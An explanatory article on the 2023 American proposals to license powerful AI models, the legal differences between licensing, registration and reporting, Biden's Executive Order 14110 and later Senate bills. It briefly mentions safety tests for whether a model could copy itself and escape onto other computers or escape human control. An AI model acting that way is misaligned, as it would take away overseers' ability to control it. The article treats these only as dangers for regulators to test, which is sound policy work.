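# The 2023 proposals to license AI models in the United States, and why the White House chose reporting instead

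## Licensing, registration and reporting, and what a president can order alone

In 2023 several prominent people in American technology and politics proposed that companies should need the federal government's permission to develop or release the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested this to a Senate subcommittee in May. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included a version of it in a framework for legislation in September. On October 30, President Joe Biden instead signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of certain large models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results but gave no official the power to stop those developers.

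The White House may have chosen reporting because it lacked the legal power to require licenses, because the companies steered it toward something milder, or because nobody could say which models should need a license. Weighing these explanations requires knowing how a license differs from weaker tools and what a president can do without Congress.

### Four tools, from weakest to strongest

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and no official has to approve. A company that breaks one may damage its reputation but ordinarily faces no penalty, unless a consumer regulator treats the broken promise as deception. For example, a senior official announced on a White House press call in May 2023 that major AI companies had agreed to let thousands of people probe their models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. If a company had pulled out, the government could have done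 little more than complain.

A reporting requirement legally obliges a company to disclose specified information, and the government can punish it for failing to do so. The reporting rule itself does not let the government forbid the activity because of what it learns. *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023), by a working group of federal advisers on the National AI Advisory Committee, gives the financial filings of public companies as an example of a duty to disclose. A company must file even terrible results, and the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot shut it down because of them.

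Registration requires a company or person to get onto an official list, usually before starting an activity, and to keep the entry up to date. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) likens it to ticking a box, because officials want to know who is doing what so that they can respond when something goes wrong, and do not judge whether the applicant deserves to go ahead. Acting without registering is itself an offense, however. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, anyone who agrees to act for a foreign government or another foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and may not begin the covered work before doing so. A willful breach can bring five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both. Proposals to register AI models mostly follow the same pattern, according to Guha and colleagues. The developer would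 file details of a model's design, size and training, and nobody could operate an unregistered model.

In practice, the penalty for breaking a reporting rule depends on whether anyone enforces it. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, and delay can cost them thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study that found almost 55% of sampled trials had broken the reporting rules. Yet officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health had avoided punishing anyone.

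Licensing makes an otherwise legal activity illegal until the government permits it. An agency reviews the applicant or the product against some standard and can refuse a license. It can also revoke one, so a holder who breaks the conditions risks losing the right to continue as well as a fine. Anyone who goes ahead without a license breaks the law even if no harm follows. A certificate, by contrast, is often optional. A mortgage broker needs a license to arrange any loans, while a professional certificate may only help the broker win customers.

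The National AI Advisory Committee working group lists "premarket approval", the system for new drugs and some medical devices, separately from licensing, a term it reserves mainly for rules about who is qualified to do something. A medical license applies to a person and drug approval to a product, but the government must grant both in advance and may refuse, so both are licenses in the sense that matters for the 2023 debate.

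The useful test for a license is whether an official can refuse, because official names are a poor guide. Pesticide makers "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs each pesticide's costs and benefits before it approves the registration, so it is effectively granting a license. Makers of medical devices all register with the FDA and list their products. Makers of the simplest devices need to do little else before sale, while some riskier devices also need the agency's approval. Guha and colleagues add that a disclosure rule can be so expensive to follow that only a few firms can afford to comply, which makes it work like a license or a ban.

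### Two familiar licenses, both created by Congress

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The company must submit full reports of its studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness, the drug's components and composition, the methods and facilities for making it, specimens of the label, and samples if the government asks for them. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, acting through the FDA, then has 180 days, unless the two sides agree on a longer period, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing on whether it is approvable. The company has 30 days to request the hearing. If the company's evidence falls short, the drug stays off the market, and the government does not have to show that it has hurt anyone.

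The agency may also monitor a product after approving it and after it reaches the market, and its findings can lead to a recall. This system is based on an act of Congress, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, or *P.L. 75–717* (1938), which Congress has since amended.

Nuclear power law is stricter than drug law, which focuses on the moment of sale. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) prohibits making, acquiring, possessing, using, importing or exporting a nuclear facility without a license from what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so unlicensed possession alone is a violation. Congress added that rule in 1954.

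The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors in stages. Under the older procedure, which most plants now running went through, a company first needs a construction permit. It submits a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report, and financial and antitrust information, which the Commission reviews for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. The permit lets the company build the plant, but it needs a separate license to operate it. Since 1989, a company has been able to apply instead for a combined license that covers both steps, with conditions attached to operation, according to the Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. Members of the public can comment on applications and take part in hearings, which Guha and colleagues note is rare among licensing systems.

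### A license to train and a license to release

Training an AI model and releasing it are separate acts, and a government could require permission for either. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through specialized chips to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Releasing the model means making it available to other people, either through the developer's own servers or, if it is an open-weight model, by letting them download the parameters and run it on their own machines.

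A release license would let developers train any model they liked. The model would already exist when they applied, so the regulator could judge it by its performance, including in red-team tests, in which people look for weaknesses by trying to make a model fail or do harm. This design is closest to drug approval, and Guha and colleagues found that most of the AI licensing proposals they reviewed were of this kind.

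A training license would come earlier, before there is a finished model to test, so the regulator would have to judge the developer and its plans. Researchers who thought such a license might become necessary suggested requiring protection against theft, a risk assessment before the training run begins, and a register of safety incidents. Developers would also have to be able to tell in advance whether the rule applies to them. The rule could use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a developer needs a license. The National AI Advisory Committee working group mentions licensing training runs above a certain computational scale.

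The two designs would cover different cases. A release license would not apply, or would come too late, if a model were stolen or leaked before its release, or if a company used it internally without ever offering it to the public. A license for wide release also might not have applied to Meta's partial release of its LLaMA model in early 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, shared the model's parameters with researchers who applied for access, and within about a week users had posted them on several websites.

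Revoking a license would also work better for some models than others. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the regulator can have it switched off. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the regulator can punish the developer, but the copies remain. The comparison with nuclear plants fails here because people can't copy a reactor as they can a model.

Some proposals would license the company rather than individual models, much as states license doctors and lawyers. This choice doesn't determine the stage at which a license is required, since a government could license a firm to train models, to release them, or to do business at all.

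### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, addressed mostly to officials of the executive branch. Richards (2021), in the Congressional Research Service introduction *Executive Orders*, points out that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders and that the Constitution does not mention them. Presidents' authority to issue them is nonetheless settled. But an order cannot create new power. To have the force of law, it must draw on power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the powers of the office, or under a statute by which Congress has delegated power.

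Issuing an executive order is simpler than passing a law and requires no vote in Congress. Typically, an agency or White House official writes a draft, the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to the agencies concerned, and Justice Department lawyers check that it is legal. President John F. Kennedy set out the formal steps in a 1962 order, but presidents have sometimes skipped them without legal consequence.

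Courts can check an executive order after the president issues it. To decide whether the president had the power to act at all, judges use Justice Robert Jackson's framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. Presidential power is strongest where Congress has authorized the act, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where the president goes against what Congress has decided. If an order rests on a statute, judges may also have to decide how much power Congress delegated in that statute.

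A president who wants to make AI companies obtain licenses therefore needs an existing law that lets an agency refuse permission for the activity. If there is one, the president can order the agency to use it. Otherwise, the president can ask Congress for a new law, ask the companies for promises, or use lesser powers, such as a power to demand information. A president who tried to set up a licensing agency by order would also need Congress to appropriate the money to run it.

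Biden's executive order consisted largely of instructions to departments, with deadlines. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) reports that the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require the reports from developers and 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI. Biden needed a statute to impose the reporting duty on private companies, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and question private industry for national defense. Presidents do not control independent regulatory agencies in the same way as departments, so the order used softer wording for them and on some matters only encouraged them to take part.

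Orders are also easy to undo. A later president can generally revoke one by issuing another, as Richards explains, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated to the president. Congress can also write an order's contents into a statute, which binds later presidents until Congress repeals it, but it never did so with Executive Order 14110.

### From ChatGPT to the revocation

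The main events took a little over two years.

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.
- May 4, 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of four leading AI companies at the White House. On the White House press call the evening before, an official had said that the government would use its existing powers to hold companies accountable, and that the president wanted Congress to act on a bipartisan basis.
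- May 16, 2023: Altman proposed licensing in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- July 21, 2023: Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their models.
- September 8, 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework, with an independent body that would grant licenses.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
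- January 20, 2025: President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it.

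## Who proposed a license in 2023 and what each proposal would have required

The people who called for a license in 2023 disagreed about what it should cover. Some wanted to license only models more powerful than anything then on the market. Others would have started with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, and two senators would have added face-recognition software. Most of the proposals were vague about penalties, and several left open whether an official could refuse a license.

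### Altman's spoken and written versions

Altman testified on May 16 alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each of them for two or three reforms they would make if they could. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before its developer could deploy it. One test might check whether the model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would audit the results.

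That is a true license, because the agency could refuse permission. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had already compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for one. Graham suggested that the threat of being put out of business would encourage companies to behave, and Altman agreed that an agency should have the power to shut them down.

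Altman's written proposal was weaker than his spoken one. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. When he read his opening statement aloud, he said "licensing and testing requirements" instead, leaving out registration.

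The change of wording affects what Congress would have had to do. Requiring developers to register powerful models, without giving the government power to refuse them, could have met the written proposal but would have fallen well short of what Altman told Kennedy. The written version suggests that the government bring together a broad range of experts and organizations to write the safety standards and keep them up to date, and it doesn't call for a new agency.

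Altman was also inconsistent about which models should need a license. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman answered that he did not want one for what models could do at the time. He wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said getting there might take a long time.

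Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, then pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated, and asked Altman for a definition. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, although officials would have to adjust it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by capabilities, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named helping to create new biological agents and persuading or manipulating people.

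Altman's persuasion example is hard to reconcile with his answer to Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Hawley that one of his greatest concerns was the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade, with an election due the following year. If persuasion had been the threshold, GPT-4 might already have crossed it.

He wanted to exempt start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects working on less capable models so that a license would not slow them down, though he said some other rules might apply to them. The only penalty he discussed was losing the license. He did not say what should happen to a developer that never applied for one.

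### Marcus's safety review and IBM's dissent

Marcus proposed requiring a license to release a model. He told Kennedy that the government should review a model's safety before widespread deployment, as the FDA does with drugs, and gave the example of a product about to reach a hundred million people. He separately proposed an agency that would monitor products already on the market and could recall them. He thought the job was big enough for a cabinet-level organization, and he also favored an international agency.

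Marcus told Hirono that to get a license, a developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the product's benefits outweighed its harms, and that qualified outside scientists would check it. This standard is closer to drug law than Altman's, which was based on tests for particular dangerous abilities and did not require the developer to show any benefit.

Marcus's proposal is less clear about whom it would have covered. A rule about widespread deployment would have applied mostly to large companies. But his example of a product that needed review was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that outside developers had built within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT. Auto-GPT let a language model use the internet and work with source code, and Marcus wanted an outside agency to be satisfied with its cybersecurity before anyone released it. A rule covering products like Auto-GPT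 would have applied to some of the small open-source developers Altman wanted to exempt.

Montgomery, speaking for a large technology company, opposed the licensing agency that the other two witnesses supported. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risks, rather than the underlying technology. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk uses and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, because existing regulators could already act in their own fields. Her answer on whether AI tools should need a license was "some of them potentially, yes".

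### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

Six days later Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about AI far more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

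They expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers were meeting safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. It might find the largest projects by tracking their computing power and energy use.

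The nuclear comparison is loose because the International Atomic Energy Agency does not license power plants. National regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do that. OpenAI's authority would have had more control over developers than the agency has over power plants, since a power to restrict deployment comes close to a power to refuse it. The post named no penalties and set no date. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the authority's likely rules, and individual countries could then put them into law.

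The three founders were more definite that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without what they called burdensome mechanisms, such as licenses and audits. They thought the systems then in use posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. GPT-4 would therefore not have needed a license under this plan, which matches what Altman told Hirono.

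### Microsoft's licenses for models and data centers

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published on May 25, 2023, with a foreword by company president Brad Smith, was the most detailed company plan. It endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new regulator to run the licensing system. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and had built the Iowa data center where OpenAI developed GPT-4, which had more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips.

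Microsoft divided the AI industry into three layers and proposed different rules for each. It thought existing law would mostly be enough for the top layer, applications, which are the products people use. For example, a bank may not discriminate when it approves mortgages, whether or not it uses AI to make the decision. Regulators would, however, need more staff who understand AI.

The middle layer is the models. A company would need a license to develop or deploy a "highly capable" one, a category that Microsoft meant to cover only a small number of models at the frontier. Microsoft suggested that applicants should have to:

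- notify the regulator before large training runs
- assess the risks, looking especially for dangerous or unexpected capabilities
- have both their own staff and outside experts test the model before release
- pass several checkpoints along the way

After release, the developer would have had to keep monitoring the model. The plan covered both training and release, so it went further than drug approval or Marcus's review. To decide which models needed a license, Microsoft would have started with a compute threshold and switched to a capability threshold as soon as possible. It conceded that compute was an imperfect measure and unlikely to last.

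Microsoft also proposed licenses for the bottom layer, the data centers, which Altman had not mentioned. An operator would need its own license to host highly capable models, and would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps for compliance with export controls. Licensed operators might also have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Microsoft reasoned that frontier models need so much specialized equipment that the data center is a good place to enforce the rules, because a developer without a license would struggle to find somewhere to train.

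Microsoft also wanted AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, to run only in licensed data centers. The systems would need "safety brakes" that let people shut them down if they behaved in unintended ways, and the data center would provide a second way to intervene. A utility could apply for a license for its own facility, so it would not have to rent space from a large cloud company.

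Like OpenAI, Microsoft did not specify penalties. It also supported a national registry where the public could look up high-risk AI systems and how organizations were using them.

Microsoft, which had the most complete plan for a license, asked for an executive order on government purchasing five months before Biden signed his order. Microsoft's proposed order would have required companies selling critical AI systems to the government to declare that they followed a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The paper proposed licensing separately, in a part about new laws and regulations.

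### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8. In his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections. It was a short outline of what a law should contain. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws and proposals, reproduces it in five paragraphs.

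Licensing comes first. The other four parts would have:

- made AI companies liable for harms, including through lawsuits by the people affected, and made clear that they could not rely on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post
- used export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries
- required developers to disclose information about their models' training data, accuracy and safety, and required AI providers to mark deepfakes
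- given people notice, and a right to human review, when companies use AI to make important decisions about them, with strict limits on generative AI involving children

A company would have needed a license to develop a "sophisticated" general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, or a model for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The second requirement depended on what the model was for, so it could apply to a model of any size, however little computing power went into it. The plans from Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft had no such rule, apart from Microsoft's special treatment of critical infrastructure.

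The wording mixes licensing with registration. The heading is about a "licensing regime", but the first sentence under it only requires companies to "register" with an independent oversight body. The rest of the paragraph reads more like a license. Developers would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit companies that applied. Those conditions would mean little if the body had to approve every applicant. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) also interpreted it as a license, and reported that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4.

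Even on that reading, the senators did not say whether a company needed the license before it began training a model or only before releasing it. Their conditions concern the programs a company runs, so the oversight body might have approved a developer with good procedures without judging whether a particular model was safe. The senators also set no fines. Enforcement would have come from the oversight body, private lawsuits and possibly state attorneys general.

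The framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to guard against regulatory capture, the risk that companies come to control their own regulator. The rules were partly meant to stop people moving back and forth between the body and the industry. The body would also have kept a public database of AI systems and serious incidents, and reported on AI's effects on jobs.

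The senators held a hearing on the framework on September 12. In his opening statement, which his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism. He told colleagues who thought existing laws were enough that the country has safety laws for aircraft and drugs but still needs separate ones for cars and medical devices.

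The three witnesses helped him in different ways. The law firm summary *Oversight of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2023) records that Smith called the framework a strong and positive step. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that developers should not release frontier models until they were safe, but he dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction and warned that no single country or company controls a chokepoint for AI. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought that audits, assessments and certifications were half-measures on their own. He wanted lawmakers to ask first whether some AI systems should exist at all, which a licensing body can avoid asking if it only checks whether applicants have the right procedures.

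On the day of the hearing, Microsoft published *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), in which Smith backed a licensing regime with a risk-based approach to "AI models and uses". This was broader than Microsoft's May paper, which relied on existing law for most uses of AI. Smith did not say which uses should need a license, so he may only have been endorsing the senators' general direction.

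CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, said the government would have to define the harms it wanted developers to prevent before it could license them. The framework did not define those harms, and it gave only one example of each kind of model it covered. The center did not oppose licensing, and its executive director had told a House committee in June that a new agency might be needed to license AI software.

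### Two bills for a new agency

Two bills introduced in 2023 would have created a new technology regulator, and neither would have licensed AI models.

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, reintroduced his Digital Platform Commission Act two days after Altman's testimony. The bill would have created a five-member commission to regulate digital platforms. Platforms that the commission considered systemically important would have had extra duties, such as audits. Bennet had updated the bill to cover companies whose content comes mainly from algorithms, which could have included the provider of a service like ChatGPT. The commission could have made rules for such a company, but the bill would not have required a license to train or release a model.

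Graham followed up his interest in licensing in July, when he and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. The bill would have required the largest technology platforms to get a license from a new commission, which could have revoked it for repeated and serious violations. The license was for running a dominant platform, so Google would probably have needed one whether or not it built AI, while an AI developer without such a platform would not have needed one, however powerful its models were.

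### How two products would have fared

Suppose a large company has trained a general-purpose model about as capable as GPT-4 and wants to offer it to the public from its own servers. Suppose also that a firm with ten employees has developed a tool that compares shoppers' faces with a store's list of suspected thieves. The table shows whether each company would have needed a license under each proposal. Some answers are judgments because the proposals were so brief.

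| Proposal | GPT-4-class model | Small firm's face-recognition tool | Regulator and stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's spoken answers | Probably not, unless persuasion counted as a threshold | No | New agency; loss of license |
| Altman's written testimony | Unclear; registration might have been enough | No | No agency named; no penalty |
| Marcus's safety review | Yes, before wide release | Only if the firm deployed it widely | New agency; recall |
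| OpenAI's post | No | No | International authority; limits on deployment |
| Microsoft's blueprint | Probably, with another license for the data center | No, but perhaps an entry in a public registry | New agency; no penalty |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Yes | Yes | Independent oversight body; enforcement action and lawsuits |
| Bennet's bill | No | No | New commission; no license to lose |
| Warren and Graham's bill | Not for the model, though the company might need one as a dominant platform | No | New commission; loss of the platform's license |

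Only the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would clearly have required a license for both products. It has no exemption for small companies, so the ten-person firm would have needed the same four programs as the maker of the GPT-4-class model. The firm's tool might well do more immediate harm, such as by leading a guard to detain the wrong shopper. But the cost of complying would have been a far greater burden for the firm than for a company the size of OpenAI or Microsoft.

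The proposals differed more on whether a GPT-4-class model would need a license than the public agreement at the hearings suggested. Altman and Marcus both told Graham that they wanted a licensing agency, but Marcus would have required approval for a product like ChatGPT, and Altman probably would not have. Biden's advisers therefore had no single licensing plan to accept or reject when they drafted the executive order. Nearly all the plans for a domestic license also relied on a new regulator, which the president could not have funded without Congress.

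### What became of the proposals in Congress

Altman's and Marcus's proposals and the OpenAI and Microsoft papers were not bills. Their best route into law was the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Blumenthal said at the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year, and Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, reported that he was aiming for a detailed proposal by then. Biden signed his order seven weeks after the hearing, and the year ended without the bill Blumenthal had hoped for. In September 2024, AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal.

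The idea came up again in 2024. Politico reported that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, planned a bill to license the deployment of advanced models, according to *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The AI bill they introduced that April, the Future of AI Innovation Act, relied on voluntary standards instead. The IAPP item also said that another bipartisan group had written to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to propose federal oversight against catastrophic risks from AI.

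Schumer and three colleagues, including Young, published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, after months of private forums with company executives, researchers and campaigners. They did not recommend a license. They asked Senate committees to work out when the government should require developers to test models before release. Their most prominent recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research and development. The Bennet and Warren–Graham bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

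Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It is much more precise than their framework, and covers systems trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) operations. GPT-4, the senators' example in 2023, would probably be exempt. OpenAI has never published the figure for it, but outside estimates are about a fifth of the threshold. The face-recognition tool would also be exempt, because the bill does not separately cover high-risk uses.

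Under the bill, the Department of Energy would set up a program to test these systems for dangers such as escaping human control or helping a foreign adversary build weapons. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model parameters on request. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban on noncompliant releases would cover open-weight models, but it would not stop a developer from using a system internally.

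This is close to a license, but the department could not block a release because of bad test results. A developer could release its model as long as it took part in the program and supplied what the department asked for. The department would write a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The Secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

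The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, showed no further action as of June 2026, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. By that June, lawmakers from both parties had turned to a broader plan, the Great American AI Act. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, describes the plan's 269-page discussion draft, which would override some state AI laws and require frontier developers to report to the government and undergo outside audits.

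## The arguments for and against requiring permission in advance

The fullest case for a license, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), came out two months after Altman's testimony. It considered how governments should treat general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. Its 24 authors included academics, lawyers and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they warned that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. Two detailed attacks on licensing appeared the same summer, and people were still making versions of the same arguments in late 2026.

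### Harms that compensation cannot repair

Most products reach the market without anyone's permission, and the law makes companies pay if their products hurt people. Anderljung and colleagues wanted stricter rules only for models whose harms could be too serious to remedy afterwards. One of their examples is an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself. A court could bankrupt the developer without compensating most of the victims.

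Another argument for requiring permission in advance is that models spread. In 2023, training one of the best models cost tens of millions of dollars, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. Rivals also caught up quickly. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and outside researchers released an open model of similar ability two years later. Critics of licensing can use the same example to argue that refusing a license to the first developer only delays the danger if outsiders can rebuild the model within two years without stealing it.

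Developers can't fully predict what their models will do, which is another reason to test them before release. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seem to have appeared suddenly, though researchers dispute this. Users also discover unexpected behavior after release. Years after GPT-3 came out, someone found that a particular nonsense word made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do.

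Amodei's remark poses a problem for supporters of a license, because if it takes a million users to reveal what a model can do, a regulator's testers will miss things too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar point in *What Should Be Done* (2026). He argued that developers learn how to make a model safe by watching large numbers of people use it, and that nobody could have designed the cybersecurity industry when software was new.

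Anderljung and colleagues proposed that, after releasing a model, a developer should carry out a lighter risk assessment every few months, watch for new ways of using the model, and remain able to withdraw it at short notice. If a license came with those conditions, the power to revoke it would matter as much as the initial decision to grant it.

### Who has to prove what

Requiring a license would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law puts it on the drug company. This would be a large change, because the developer has the model, the engineers and most of the test results.

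Requiring permission in advance also gives companies a reason to do more testing. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a study of whether drug-style regulation could work for AI, explains that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would gather for its own purposes. Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator after an approval, because much of their future profit depends on products it has not yet approved. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would be in the same position.

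A developer would still have constitutional rights against the regulator. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment might protect some models or their outputs but would not rule out regulation. Due process would be a more practical constraint, because the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

Support for licensing extended beyond the companies and senators who proposed it. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, wanted security guarantees before developers deployed the most capable models, and limits on sharing them freely. Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, backed a tiered federal license similar to Blumenthal and Hawley's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* rejected what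 it called a false choice between addressing the harms AI was already doing and addressing the catastrophes it might cause later.

### How far the main proposal went

Anderljung and colleagues wanted the government to help develop safety standards, require registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and have some way of enforcing the standards. They did not ask for licensing immediately, but listed it as one option for enforcement, along with a regulator that could fine or publicly name developers that broke the rules.

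"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, said that licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", and only where other approaches looked inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 might have burdened developers out of proportion to the risks, but that if later models could threaten public safety on a large enough scale, regulating them like aircraft or power plants "may become warranted". The paper was more tentative about requiring a license to train a model than a license to release one, and called the training license a possible complement. It did cite precedents for licensing training. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

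They also sketched how test results could determine what a developer was allowed to do:

- If a model was extremely unlikely to pose a severe risk, the developer could release it without special restrictions.
- If testers found no severe risk but remained unsure, the developer might have to restrict who could get the model's parameters and monitor its use for about a year.
- If some uses were dangerous and others were safe, the developer might have to check customers' identities, ban certain applications and limit fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a task.
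- If nobody could reliably contain a severe risk, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

An ability would count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk of harm. A model that repeated weapons information available in any library might therefore pass.

The paper left open whether powerful models would remain expensive to build, and said a different approach might be needed if millions of people could afford to make one. Developers might move abroad. Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licenses, and politicians or an authoritarian government could abuse the power to refuse them. Rules written too early could reflect a poor understanding of the technology and be hard to change. Methods for testing dangerous abilities were immature, and the government lacked expert staff.

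They nonetheless concluded that uncertainty about the best approach was no reason to delay. They thought governments could immediately encourage standards and consider ways to see more of what developers were doing. The most detailed academic case for licensing therefore supported starting with something close to the reporting rules that Biden ordered that October, and keeping licensing as an option for later.

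### Whether anyone could enforce it

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) first objected that malicious developers would not apply for licenses. The government would have to catch them, perhaps by making data centers report customers who used a great deal of computing power. But the cost of training a model to any given level of ability keeps falling, so officials would have to monitor more and more people.

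Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the cost of training an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days, which comes to about $800,000 at the cheapest cloud price they found.

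These figures are a strong argument against a license based on a fixed level of ability, but a weaker one against a license that covers only the most advanced models, because each new generation of leading models has cost more to train than the last. Carpenter and Ezell note that the large training runs these models need take place in big data centers, where the companies supplying the computing power can see them. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but they still thought it would require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer cooperated, and would gain "a few years" at most.

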